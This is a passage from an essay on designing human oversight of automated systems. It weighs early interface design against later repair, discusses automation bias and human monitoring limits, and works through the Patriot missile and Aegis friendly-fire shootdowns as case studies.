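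The study found no consistent increase in the time needed to resolve defects that were found later. A design defect took a median of 11 minutes to resolve in a design review and 13 minutes in system testing. The median for requirements defects rose from 13 minutes in a requirements review to 24 in system testing, but individual times varied so much that the difference was not statistically significant. The only significant increase was for defects from the planning phase, which took 8 minutes in a requirements review and 24 minutes in tests of individual components. Even slow repairs lengthened by modest factors, with the 90th percentile for requirements defects rising from 42 minutes to 126.

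The data stop at delivery, which is a serious limitation for anyone interested in retrofits. Menzies and colleagues reply that the older studies reported steep increases well before delivery. One of Boehm's charts, for example, showed a 40-fold rise by acceptance testing, and nothing like that appeared in the newer data. This is a strong argument against the idea that delay always multiplies costs, but it doesn't show what happens once a system has users.

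The projects were also mostly small. The median team had six people and worked for about two months. About a quarter of the fixes were to documentation. Every team used the Team Software Process, a management method with regular reviews to catch defects early, and two of the study's four authors worked at the institute that developed it. Menzies and colleagues say that delay may still be expensive in very large, architecturally complex or safety-critical systems.

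The three bodies of evidence differ in ways that matter for oversight:

| Source | What it measured | Kind of project | Covers changes after delivery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boehm | Relative cost of fixing an error, in labour or money | Large software projects of the 1970s | Yes |
| Stecklein and colleagues | Relative cost of fixing a mistake in the requirements | Spacecraft, military aircraft and satellites | Yes |
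| Menzies and colleagues | Working time per defect | Mostly small commercial software projects | No |

### Hardware, certification and retraining

All three sources are about errors, but oversight often needs to change because operators have discovered that they need the system to do something different, even though it may work as its designers intended. The pilots with three drones have a working display, but their squadron has changed the job, and someone has to design for the new one.

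The sources also give little guidance on hardware, which is likely to be the largest expense in retrofitting aircraft. Hardware costs grow with the size of the fleet. A company can copy new software to 200 aircraft for almost nothing, but it has to install a new switch 200 times, taking an aircraft out of service each time. Only the NASA figures cover hardware, and their published summary does not separate hardware costs from software costs.

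The cost of certification, the formal approval that a system is safe to use, depends more on what a change might disrupt than on its length. A ten-line code change may need an afternoon of tests if it is in a display, but months if it is in the flight controls. Retraining costs grow with the number of operators, who may also have to unlearn a habit.

Boehm and Menzies could both be right because of the retesting and retraining that a late change requires. Suppose a programmer needs 10 hours to make a change, whether before or after delivery. After delivery, the organisation must also spend 2,000 hours retesting the system and 4 hours retraining each of 300 pilots, for a total of 3,210 hours. Before delivery, it would have had to run the tests and train the pilots anyway, so the change would have added only about 10 hours. The delay makes the change take about 321 times as many hours, even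 though the programming is no harder.

Several changes can share much of that work. If engineers release ten such changes together, and the same tests and training cover them all, the total is 3,300 hours, or 330 per change, and the multiplier falls from 321 to 33. Regular scheduled updates therefore reduce the extra work of making changes later, although each problem remains for operators until the next update.

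Early decisions about the architecture can also keep later costs down. Menzies and colleagues describe a missile defence system with a million lines of code, where changes to the design took only about twice as much effort as changes during implementation and testing. The cost of fixes rose slowly as the project went on, which Boehm attributed to a development process that had concentrated on removing risks in the architecture early.

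### Preparing for changes without choosing them

This suggests an intermediate position, in which designers settle early the things that are expensive to change and leave the rest until operators have some experience. Menzies and colleagues see the US Department of Defense moving towards this division. An aircraft carrier's basic design needs a lot of work in advance because mistakes in it may be too expensive to correct. Smaller projects within the ship, such as lift controls and radar displays, can change more freely, provided that their connections to the rest of the ship are well defined.

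The early work on oversight would consist mainly of four provisions. The first is access points, which are places in the machine's logic where outside information can enter and have a lasting effect. An example is a second slot in the drone's threat record for the pilot's estimate. The designers would only need to suspect that pilots will sometimes have better information than the library, without knowing in advance that it would be wrong about one particular battery.

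Logs would record what the drone detected, which routes it considered, why it rejected them, and what the pilot saw and did. They are especially useful for finding workarounds. If pilots keep entering arrival times that do not match their orders, an analyst can notice the pattern and ask them why.

The software could also have spare authority settings, so that each function could wait for approval, act unless the pilot vetoes it, or act and then report. The first squadrons could require approval for everything, and commanders could relax the rule for some functions after a year of good results, or restore it after a bad month. But spare settings add to the testing. Five functions with three settings each have 243 possible combinations, so engineers would probably have to approve a few and lock the others.

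Finally, an open software interface is a published format for exchanging data and commands with the drone. It lets another company build a better display without access to the drone's code. Attackers and badly written programs can also use it to send commands, so the drone has to check who sent each command and whether it is safe to obey.

Advocates of coactive design could accept most of this. An interdependence analysis is a reasonable way to choose the access points, and they already expect designers to revise the table as they learn. The remaining disagreement is about how much detail to settle before anyone has used the system. The right amount probably depends on how dangerous the first mistakes would be. If a confusing map slows a pilot down, a later update can fix it, but a drone that attacks the wrong target may kill someone before the designers learn anything.

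Trials with real operators can provide some of the experience that comes from use, at lower risk, as long as the design can still change in response. The US Air Force is having operational units test its drones. Hawley criticises military development for moving in one direction, from requirements to a finished system, with too little feedback from users.

### When early access is worth its price

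Preparing for later changes costs money even if nobody ever makes them. Let C be the extra cost of building an access point during the original design, and p the probability that experience will show a need for it. Let L be the cost of making the change later without the access point, and S the cost of making it later with one. On average, the access point is worth building if

C < p × (L − S)

Suppose the second slot in the drone's threat record costs $4 million to design and test. If pilots turn out to need it and it isn't there, engineers have to rewrite the record and retest everything that reads it, for $30 million. If it is there, they only have to add a control to the display and train the pilots, for $6 million. For simplicity, assume that the need arises at most once and that a dollar later is worth the same as a dollar now. The expected costs are then:

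| Chance that pilots need the change | With early access | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $4.6 million | $3 million |
| 1 in 6 | $5 million | $5 million |
| 1 in 3 | $6 million | $10 million |

The access point is worth its cost if the chance that pilots will need it is above one in six. This threshold depends heavily on how much late changes cost, which is disputed. If rewriting the record later would cost only $8 million, the access point could save at most $2 million, so it would not be worth $4 million even if the designers were certain that pilots would need it. If late changes are cheap, then, that is a reason not to prepare for them as well as a reason not to settle everything at the start.

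The envisioned world problem raises the threshold. Suppose an access point designed in advance has only an even chance of suiting the change that pilots eventually want, and the engineers must otherwise do the full rewrite. The expected saving halves, so the access point is worth building only if the chance of needing a change is above one in three.

If the access point also saves time, it is worth building even when the chance of needing it is lower. Suppose it suits the change and cuts the work from 18 months to 3. If the Air Force restricts the drones' flights during the work, at a cost of $1 million a month, the access point saves another $15 million and is worth building if the chance of needing it is above about one in ten. If the drones fly without restrictions, the extra months without the access point bring a greater risk of an accident, and the designers have to decide how much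 they would pay to avoid that added risk.

The designers will also have more than one possible change in mind. Suppose they can think of ten and expect to need exactly one, but don't know which. Ten separate access points at $4 million each would cost $40 million and save $24 million. A single $12 million provision that made any of the ten changes equally cheap would also save $24 million, for a net saving of $12 million. Logs and open interfaces are attractive because they can help with many different changes. A specialised access point is easier to justify when operators of similar systems have already needed one.

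## The view that human limits matter more than timing

Some specialists argue that people monitor reliable machines poorly no matter when the interface was designed, so the choice between early and late design is secondary. They doubt that a pilot with the right display and controls will notice when a drone's route is wrong, which advocates of early design and of later changes both tend to assume.

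The classic source for this view is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants. Engineers install an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". If a computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, the person cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the engineers automated the decision because human judgement was inadequate, the operator's judgement is a weak reason for overruling the computer.

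### How attention and skill decline

Bainbridge cited research by Mackworth showing that even highly motivated people can effectively watch a display on which little happens for only about half an hour. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. One traditional remedy was to make operators log the readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

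Keeping operators busy with other work does not stop them from missing automation failures. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) put people in a flight simulation for three 30-minute sessions. The participants did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand while automation handled the engine-status task, and they had to notice when the automation failed. Every group had a low probability of detecting the failures during the first 40 minutes with the automation.

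These participants had plenty to do, which may have caused the problem. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed such studies in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that people neglect an automated task when manual tasks compete for their attention. Both experts and novices do this, and simple practice doesn't prevent it. An operator can therefore miss a failure because they have too little to do or too much, and a pilot who directs a drone while flying a fighter is at risk of having too much.

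Operators who only monitor also lose situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and anticipating what comes next. Bainbridge observed that people who control a plant by hand keep a running set of predictions and earlier decisions in their heads. Building this up takes time, and some operators arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A pilot with two minutes to correct a drone's route does not have that time.

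Operators' skills also decay without use. An experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new level with very few actions, while a beginner overshoots in both directions. After long periods of monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner and be unable to tell whether the readings are swinging because of a fault or because of clumsy corrections. Knowledge of how to handle unusual situations also develops only through use. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of 1983 relied on skills their operators had learned under manual control, which later generations would not have.

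Automation bias means accepting a machine's output without adequate checking. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes errors of omission, where a person does nothing because the machine raised no alert, from errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong instruction. According to Parasuraman and Manzey, training and instructions cannot prevent the bias, and it affects teams as well as individuals, so adding a second reviewer may not prevent it.

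The problem also appears with current AI. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct, had a defect that made an automatic check fail, or had a defect that passed every check. Participants readily identified the defects that failed a check but often missed those that passed, while remaining highly confident. Some ran generic checks that produced no evidence of the defect, and others found evidence but misread it. The effect may grow with use. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that extended use of AI erodes the abilities that oversight requires.

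### How much a better interface can achieve

Suppose a drone makes 100 wrong route choices in a year. The pilot looks at the map in time for 40 of them, recognises 20 as mistakes, and corrects 10.

A better display and better controls might raise the chances of recognising and correcting a mistake from 50% to 90% each, and the pilot would then prevent about 32. Even perfect displays and controls could not raise the total above 40 unless they also made the pilot look more often. If the pilot looked in time for 80 of the errors, with the chances still at 90% each, the total would be about 65.

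People who stress human limits are in effect claiming that the figure of 40 is low in real life and hard to raise. Even if they are right, the difference between 10 and 32 is large, and a programme that cannot afford to change the drone's software later may never achieve that improvement. Timing still matters, although poor vigilance limits its benefits.

Tesla, for example, tried to raise the first figure for Autopilot after the product was on sale. In 2016 the driver in the first fatal US crash involving the system was watching a film and had ignored repeated alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. Knowing the system gave little protection against distraction. Kahn and colleagues report that Tesla's then president, who tested it in the weeks before the crash, wrote that he kept missing exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls.

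US regulators later found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers had apparently played a role, and concluded that the design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars for a software update that made the alerts more prominent and could suspend the steering feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. The regulators opened a new investigation four months later, and in late 2024 it was still unclear whether the update had worked. Tesla could send the change to the whole fleet as software, but establishing that drivers now watch the road is much harder.

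### Oversight as an excuse for faulty systems

A rule that requires people to check an algorithm may do harm if they are unable to do so. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 such policies. Some forbid decisions made solely by an algorithm, some require that officials remain free to overrule it, and others require "meaningful" human input. Green argues that all of them assume people can oversee algorithms, and that the evidence suggests they cannot.

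A policy of human oversight can cause harm when an agency wants to use an algorithm that critics consider unreliable. The agency promises that an official will review every result, which weakens the critics' objection, and goes ahead. The official misses most of the errors, and when someone suffers from one, the agency and the vendor can blame the official. The policy gives everyone a false sense of security and legitimises an algorithm that might otherwise have been rejected.

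Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after approval. Little has changed in practice. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) still describes human review as the default safeguard in US policy on government AI.

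A poor reviewer is still better than none if the agency would have used the algorithm anyway, because an official who catches 10 errors out of 100 spares some people harm. But if the promise of review got the algorithm approved, the reviewer has prevented 10 errors and helped to cause the other 90. Whether the public is worse off also depends on how many mistakes officials made before they had the algorithm.

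### Control through decisions made in advance

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, starts from a similar premise about weapons in a 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. In Santoro's example, an intelligence report links a threat to a white van, and soldiers who then see one have to judge it by its movements, its timing and how far it departs from local habits. Santoro argues that if those cues are systematic, engineers can put them into a model, but if the soldiers are instead relying on intuition affected by stress and fatigue, their power to override the machine is a poor safeguard.

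Any method of judging vans also has to trade missed threats against false alarms. Suppose 1,000 white vans pass through an area and five carry explosives. At one setting, a system flags four of the five and 10 harmless vans. At a more sensitive setting, it flags all five and 60 harmless vans. The choice depends on how much risk to soldiers and civilians is acceptable, and Santoro wants this settled beforehand in line with doctrine, the rules of engagement and the law. People therefore exercise control mainly through the design, and they cannot reliably correct a badly designed system while it is running.

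Santoro also answers the objection that combat is too unpredictable for a model. If a situation is too new for a system trained on extensive data, he sees no reason to expect one operator under pressure to do better. This is the weakest step in his argument, because an operator may recognise that a situation is strange and hold fire without being able to classify the van. The operator may also know something the machine does not, like the pilot who had learned at a briefing that the missiles were an older type. Santoro's conclusion applies only to operators who have no more information than the system.

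Santoro's alternative to last-minute approval still depends on monitoring, because he would have operators watch for signs that the whole system is failing, such as a gradual drift in its pattern of engagements. He expects assistive technology to help, and operators would have more time to think about a drift over several days than about a single van. But such failures should be rare, and Bainbridge's argument implies that people will be bad at noticing them.

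Green and Santoro agree that people cannot reliably correct a machine's individual decisions, but they draw different conclusions. Green would make agencies justify an algorithm before using it, and some would have to do without one. Santoro assumes that armed forces will use these systems and wants to move human judgement into their design. Part of the difference comes from the available alternatives. A welfare office can go back to having officials decide, while Santoro has in mind military engagements that leave very little time to decide.

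Timing still matters in both arguments. Green wants evidence before adoption, and Santoro puts most of the control in decisions made before deployment. Both reject the assumption that a person at the end of the process will make up for earlier mistakes.

### Giving the operator a different task

The main reply is that the experiments show how people perform as passive monitors, and designers can give them a different job. Bainbridge herself suggested letting operators control the process by hand briefly in every shift, or giving them simulator practice where that was impractical. She wrote that machines should fail obviously instead of degrading gradually, and that if operators must follow a computer's decisions in detail, it should make them by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even if this reduces efficiency somewhat. She also discussed reversing the roles, so that the computer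 advises operators and catches their errors.

Parasuraman and colleagues tested a version of the first suggestion. Halfway through the second session, the computer handed the engine task back to everyone in one group for ten minutes. In a second group, it handed the task back only to participants who had monitored poorly up to then. Control groups kept the automation throughout. Afterwards, the first two groups detected significantly more failures than before.

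This is good evidence that poor monitoring is not a fixed human trait. The experiment also changed who was in control, and engineers could add a handback rule to an existing machine if it already had a manual mode. But only about 40 minutes of automated flight remained after the handback, so the experiment cannot show whether the benefit would last for weeks. No group spent the ten minutes on something else, so the benefit may have come from the practice, the interruption, or the reminder that the engine mattered.

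Giving operators more to do does not always help. Bainbridge cites an experiment by Ephrath in which computer assistance made performance worse, because operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. An active role has to let the operator contribute something. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that human variability is an indispensable asset and that few of the usual remedies would work without it. One example is the robot operator who found another way to engage reverse after the automatic routine failed.

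A convincing test would keep the machine the same and randomly assign operators to passive or active roles for several months. Half of each group would use an interface designed with the machine, and half would use one added later. Researchers would count missed failures, unnecessary interventions and mistakes during manual control. If active operators did well with both interfaces and passive operators did badly with both, the operator's role would matter more than timing, but human limits would be less of an obstacle than the pessimists believe.

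Such a test would be expensive. If the machine fails once in 1,000 hours, 100 operators working 500 hours each would encounter only about 50 failures, which is 12 or 13 for each of the four combinations. Researchers could plant extra failures, but Bainbridge warned that operators stop trusting a system that fails too often. They might then watch it more closely than they would a reliable one, so the results might not apply to reliable systems.

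### Where the three positions part

People disagree about whether a poor control concept can be repaired. Advocates of early design expect late repairs to often fall short or cost too much, while those who would wait expect experience to show which repairs are worthwhile. People who stress human limits, including Hawley, who has doubts about supervisory control, expect little from new displays or extra training if the operator still has nothing to do but watch.

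They also disagree about whether early design can anticipate real use. Coactive designers think analysis can identify most of what operators will need and leave them with options for the rest, while Woods and Dekker expect the new system to change the job. Proponents of the human-limits view predict with some confidence that people will check a reliable machine less and less, but this prediction is too general to show a designer which failure people will miss. In *Challenges of Human Oversight* (2025), a report on a meeting of specialists from several disciplines, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues concluded that effective oversight "can only be achieved iteratively". They listed the overseer's self-control as a condition for it, along with access to information and the power to act.

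The last dispute is about how much failure remains under the best available design. Kahn and colleagues call automation bias a tractable problem, though they accept that a human in the loop cannot prevent every accident. Judging by Green's argument, many failures will often remain. If a pilot with an excellent interface and a well-chosen role still misses 35 of 100 drone errors, the Air Force has to decide whether the drone is safe enough to use with that many uncorrected errors.

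## Can a poor control concept be repaired? The Patriot missile system

The US Army's Patriot air defence system entered service in 1984. In 2003 Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, and the Army then spent years trying to improve how crews supervise the system. Few other machines have a public record of an early control concept, its failure in combat and an attempt to repair it.

Much of that record comes from John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years. He warned the Army about Patriot's automatic mode a decade before the shootdowns and helped investigate them, so he is well informed but not neutral. The full reports of the Army's boards of inquiry are classified.

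### A mode borrowed from another weapon

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control van. The computer classifies each object on the radar by its flight path and by whether it answers an electronic identification query. In semi-automatic mode, the crew must authorise every engagement, whereas in automatic mode the computer fires unless someone stops it. This is roughly the difference between levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

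Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, recalls asking one of the manufacturer's engineers where the logic of the automatic mode came from. The engineer said his company had adapted it from Safeguard, an anti-missile system that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was designed to counter the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, and once someone gave permission, the computer ran most of the battle. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and misidentification is much more likely.

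Hawley's main complaint is that the automatic mode was nearly all or nothing. It had few "decision leverage points", places where an operator could influence the computer's decisions while it continued to run the engagement. An example would be a way to mark one track as unreliable while the computer continued to process the others.

The Army knew about the problem before it fielded Patriot. Studies that Hawley worked on found that the automatic logic could not handle unusual or ambiguous cases reliably enough to be used against aircraft. The first guidance to units was therefore not to use it. The automatic mode stayed in the system because it was available and might be useful in some Cold War emergencies.

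### How the exception became the default

From 1988, upgrades gave Patriot a limited ability to hit short-range ballistic missiles. These arrive too fast for a person to approve each step, so crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War. Despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army came out of the war confident in the system. Kahn and colleagues report that by 2002, official guidance described automatic engagement as the default. The Army had reversed its original rule without making the system's logic suitable for crowded airspace.

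After the Gulf War, the Army also reduced the experience and training of Patriot crews. In 1992 Hawley wrote the first version of the primer on automation that he and his colleagues published in 2005. He says its warnings had no effect at the time. After the shootdowns, a technical specialist from the Army's inquiry told him that the primer had predicted everything that happened.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) describes the crew's job as changing "by degrees" from manual to supervisory control. MANPRINT is the Army's programme for taking account of people when it designs equipment. MANPRINT specialists kept checking displays and collecting questionnaires as if crews still ran the system by hand. Operational tests showed that the software sometimes misclassified what it detected. The developers assumed that operators would catch the errors, but nobody tested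 whether they could.

Patriot's original control concept was therefore only partly bad. In semi-automatic mode, the system was only slightly more automated than its predecessor, the Hawk, and it was meant for use against aircraft. The mission then changed, much as Woods's law of stretched systems would predict. Designers in 1980 could have built a good system for the original mission without foreseeing the Scuds. But they knew that the automatic logic was brittle, and they relied on an instruction to units when a technical lock would have been harder to ignore. With a lock in place, anyone who wanted to make automatic mode the default would have had to ask engineers to remove it and explain why that was safe.

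### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq began descending towards a base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. The aircraft did not answer the identification query, and the crew fired, killing both airmen.

The British inquiry's findings, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), included these contributing factors. The second column gives a change that might have removed each one:

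| Contributing factor | Possible change |
|---|---|
| The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world | Limit the criteria to the threat from Iraq |
| The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, which the crew did not know about | Fit a cockpit warning for every type of failure |
| The battery had no codes for an unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used | Load the codes |
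| The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the US, so the crew lacked the wider air picture | Deliver the equipment first |
| Crews learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system | Change the training |
| The planned return route took no account of where the Patriots were | Coordinate the planning |

Only the change to the criteria involves Patriot's own software, and none of the changes requires a different automatic mode. The automatic mode may not have been on. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. The British summary also describes the crew as launching the missile. If the crew had to approve the shot, the process already included human approval, and it did not prevent the loss of the Tornado.

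The crew had little reason to disagree with the computer. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the Tornado was one of a pair, and the other aircraft's identification equipment was working. A crew who knew this would have been more likely to override the classification, in The Cove's assessment. US Central Command put more weight on the fault in the aircraft. It concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

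Hawley says the crew had less than ten seconds to decide, while the British inquiry says about a minute. They may be counting from different points. In a minute the crew might have been able to radio a neighbouring battery, but in ten seconds they could do little more than accept or reject the computer's classification. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting would have been dangerous, though, if the track had been a real anti-radiation missile.

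### Launchers on standby

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch but also wanted to keep automatic mode. Units therefore left the computer in automatic and put their launchers on standby. The computer could still select a target, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

This needed no new software, but it gave the launcher control two functions. Bringing a launcher to ready normally prepares it to fire. With the computer in automatic mode and a target already selected, bringing the launcher to ready also fired a missile.

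Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which the director either did not know or did not remember. The first available launcher fired, and its missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

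Hawley wrote in his 2007 report that Patriot misclassified the jet as a ballistic missile. In 2017 he gave a different explanation, that the crew fired at a false track, which did not correspond to any real object. The interceptor's own seeker looked for a ballistic missile, found none and locked on to the jet. If he is right, the software could have prevented the launch only by recognising that the track was false. Being better at telling jets from missiles would not have helped, because the track did not come from a jet.

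The Army's board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the missile after launch. Hawley considered this hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The reprimand resembles the blame-shifting that Green warned about. The Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, barred them from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. This protected friendly aircraft, but crews often have too little time to get permission before a ballistic missile lands. Luckily, no more missiles came. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

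Engineers later replaced the standby measure with a control called Weapon Safe, which Hawley describes in Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011). It also prevents automatic launches, but operators must explicitly consent to engaging a particular track, so an order to prepare can no longer act as an order to fire. This is the clearest successful repair in Patriot's history, and the Army made it about two decades after fielding the system. Weapon Safe gives operators authority over each engagement but does not improve their knowledge of what they are firing at, so the crew that shot down the Tornado would probably have consented.

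### Why crews trusted the system

US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the 2003 campaign. Nine were successful against ballistic missiles, and the other two killed three allied aircrew. The Army considered this 18% error rate unacceptable. The rate is the share of engagements that were mistaken, not the chance that a passing aircraft would be shot down.

Suppose friendly aircraft flew past Patriot batteries 20,000 times during the war, and the system mistook one flight in 10,000 for a missile. It would have classified 99.99% of friendly flights correctly and still have produced two shootdowns. With only nine real missiles to engage, two of the 11 engagements would have been mistakes. An operator could watch thousands of correct classifications without seeing an error and reasonably come to trust the system in general, but that trust would be poorly founded when the system reported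 a missile. Training that explains this difference might help more than a general warning against automation bias.

### The repair programme and the 2006 test

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked how a crew could be vigilant at the right moment after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom". Hawley's team advised the Army to re-examine what Patriot automates and how much expertise its crews need. A month later the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, agreed and recommended moving Patriot towards a "man-in-the-loop" philosophy and training crews on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises".

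The Army tried to change both the software and the command structure. A new software release, Post-Deployment Build 6 (PDB-6), addressed many of the faults that had contributed to the shootdowns. The Army also added a fire coordination centre to the battalion command post, modelled on the room from which a Navy crew fights its ship. The idea was that two people in a van could no longer manage engagements alone. The centre would take over the decision to fire if its staff could show that they understood the situation better and could still decide in time.

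A Patriot unit tested both changes in 2006. Hawley reports that simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft were "still all-too-frequent", as were the conditions that lead to them, including lost tracks and failed network connections.

The unit was poorly prepared, so the errors do not show that the new software or the coordination centre was useless. Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, say that its crews completed their training events without reaching the performance objectives. The errors could have come from software that still misclassified tracks, from a command structure that passed information badly, or from crews who did not know how to use either. Hawley accepts that a test like this cannot separate the system's quality from the crew's proficiency. The organisers also rewrote some events to match the crews' abilities,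 which may have hidden other problems.

A better test would have covered all eight combinations of old or new software, with or without the coordination centre, and crews with ordinary or extended training. With 50 ambiguous tracks per combination, there would have been 200 tracks with each change and 200 without it. That is roughly enough to distinguish an error rate of 20% from one of 10%, provided that the results did not depend too much on a few unusually good or bad crews. The test would also have shown whether the effect of one change depended on another, for example if the coordination centre helped only well-trained crews.

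Some evidence suggests that they did. The Army's evaluators concluded that PDB-6 demanded more of operators than the Army's training standard provided. Michael Gilmore, the Pentagon's head of operational testing, said much the same of a later Patriot test. Hawley's team was mildly surprised to find that each design change created a need for new training. Part of the new software's apparent failure may therefore have been a training problem that the software had made worse.

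### Why training was harder to change than software

The Army's inquiry had criticised Patriot training for "rote drills". Hawley and Mares found that experienced people regarded the basic crew certificate as a learner's permit. They cite an estimate that reaching the lowest level of expertise in a complex job takes at least 5,000 hours of practice, or about two years of full-time work. The Army often moved operators to other jobs before they became proficient.

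Hawley's team and the air defence school developed a demonstration course in which expert operators coached crews through repeated practice with feedback, and the results were positive. Units could afterwards buy the extra training equipment, but by 2011 the Army had done little to adopt the teaching method, which the team thought was more important.

Hawley describes an administrative reason for this. When a test reveals a fault in equipment, the programme manager must produce a plan to correct it, and an independent evaluator follows its progress. But the evaluator in the 2006 test could not require such a plan from the commands responsible for training. A late repair can therefore stall because nobody is required to make it, even when people already know what to do and need no access to the machine.

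By 2017 the Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong. It had added more oversight of engagement decisions and was teaching trainees to question the computer's classifications. But errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when events did not go as scripted.

### What Hawley's conclusions support

Advocates of early design can quote Hawley's lesson that "going-in concepts really matter". He warns that a flawed concept can lead developers into a dead end, and cites an American air traffic control system that the government abandoned after spending more than $3.5 billion. Patriot fits this warning only in part. Its automatic mode lacked leverage points because of its original design, and this still troubled Hawley more than 30 years later, but engineers were able to add at least one useful control, Weapon Safe.

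Hawley also supports the case for learning from use. He calls the one-way process of military development an "irreversible waterfall", because most serious evaluation comes just before major decisions, when designers can change very little. He also admits that specialists like him are better at telling designers how to avoid errors once a prototype exists. This is a good argument for prototypes and repeated trials with operators, but a weaker one for waiting until a system is in service, because the Army had nearly 20 years of experience with Patriot before 2003 and the main lesson it took from the Gulf War was to trust the automatic mode.

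At his most pessimistic, Hawley concludes that reliable supervision of a complex automated system is in many respects "an unreasonable performance expectation". If so, neither early design nor later repair will achieve much. The Patriot case alone cannot establish this, because its crews were undertrained and the crew that fired on the Tornado lacked information that other units had. Nobody has published a comparable test of expert crews with a full air picture. Hawley says he is no longer sure what adequate training would be. He still favours a high level of automation against a mass missile attack, where human operators could not keep up.

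The Patriot case best supports the more limited conclusion that the Army could restore a human decision to an old system with a modest change to its controls. Giving the person enough knowledge to decide well also required changes to communications, staffing and training, which the Army made slowly or incompletely.

### The Navy's approach with Aegis

The US Navy's Aegis system defends ships against aircraft and missiles and, like Patriot, can fire automatically. Kahn and colleagues compare the two systems to show how differently organisations can use similar technology. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify each track, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode. The crew can also switch on separate functions for querying aircraft, assigning identities and removing false tracks. These functions are closer to the leverage points that Hawley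 wanted for Patriot.

Navy training also encourages more doubt about the equipment. A 1991 manual warned sailors that the identification equipment might be faulty and told them to have other aircraft look at an unidentified contact. But if time was short and the contact did not answer correctly, they had to assume it was an enemy. The Patriot crew made much the same assumption about the Tornado.

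In 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew, who were also fighting Iranian vessels, reported a military aircraft descending. The Navy spent more than ten years studying the problem and redesigned its decision displays. According to Hawley and Mares, the Navy concluded that good decisions depend on situation awareness, and that marginally skilled operators cannot develop it however good their equipment is. The Navy also decided to train whole teams to handle unfamiliar situations.

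This did not prevent another shootdown. On 22 December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy F/A-18s over the Red Sea and hit one, though nobody was killed or seriously injured. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship had misidentified the jet as a Houthi anti-ship missile. The captain made the decision to fire, which the Navy's investigation called "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Task & Purpose.

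The investigation's other findings resemble those about Patriot. Janes reports that they included too little joint training with the rest of the carrier group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning people did not challenge one another firmly enough. *Five minutes of chaos*, published in both Marine Corps Times (2025) and Air Force Times, also reports rushed training and failed equipment. The officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

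An analyst told the American Homefront Project (2025) that such accidents are rare and that the previous one involved the Vincennes. That may support the Navy's approach, but the number of accidents is hard to interpret without knowing how often each service's crews had to identify a doubtful aircraft. The two Aegis cases show that keeping the decision with people is not enough to prevent such accidents. The Vincennes crew misread correct information on the display, so giving them more authority or more data might not have helped.

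### A new command system for old launchers

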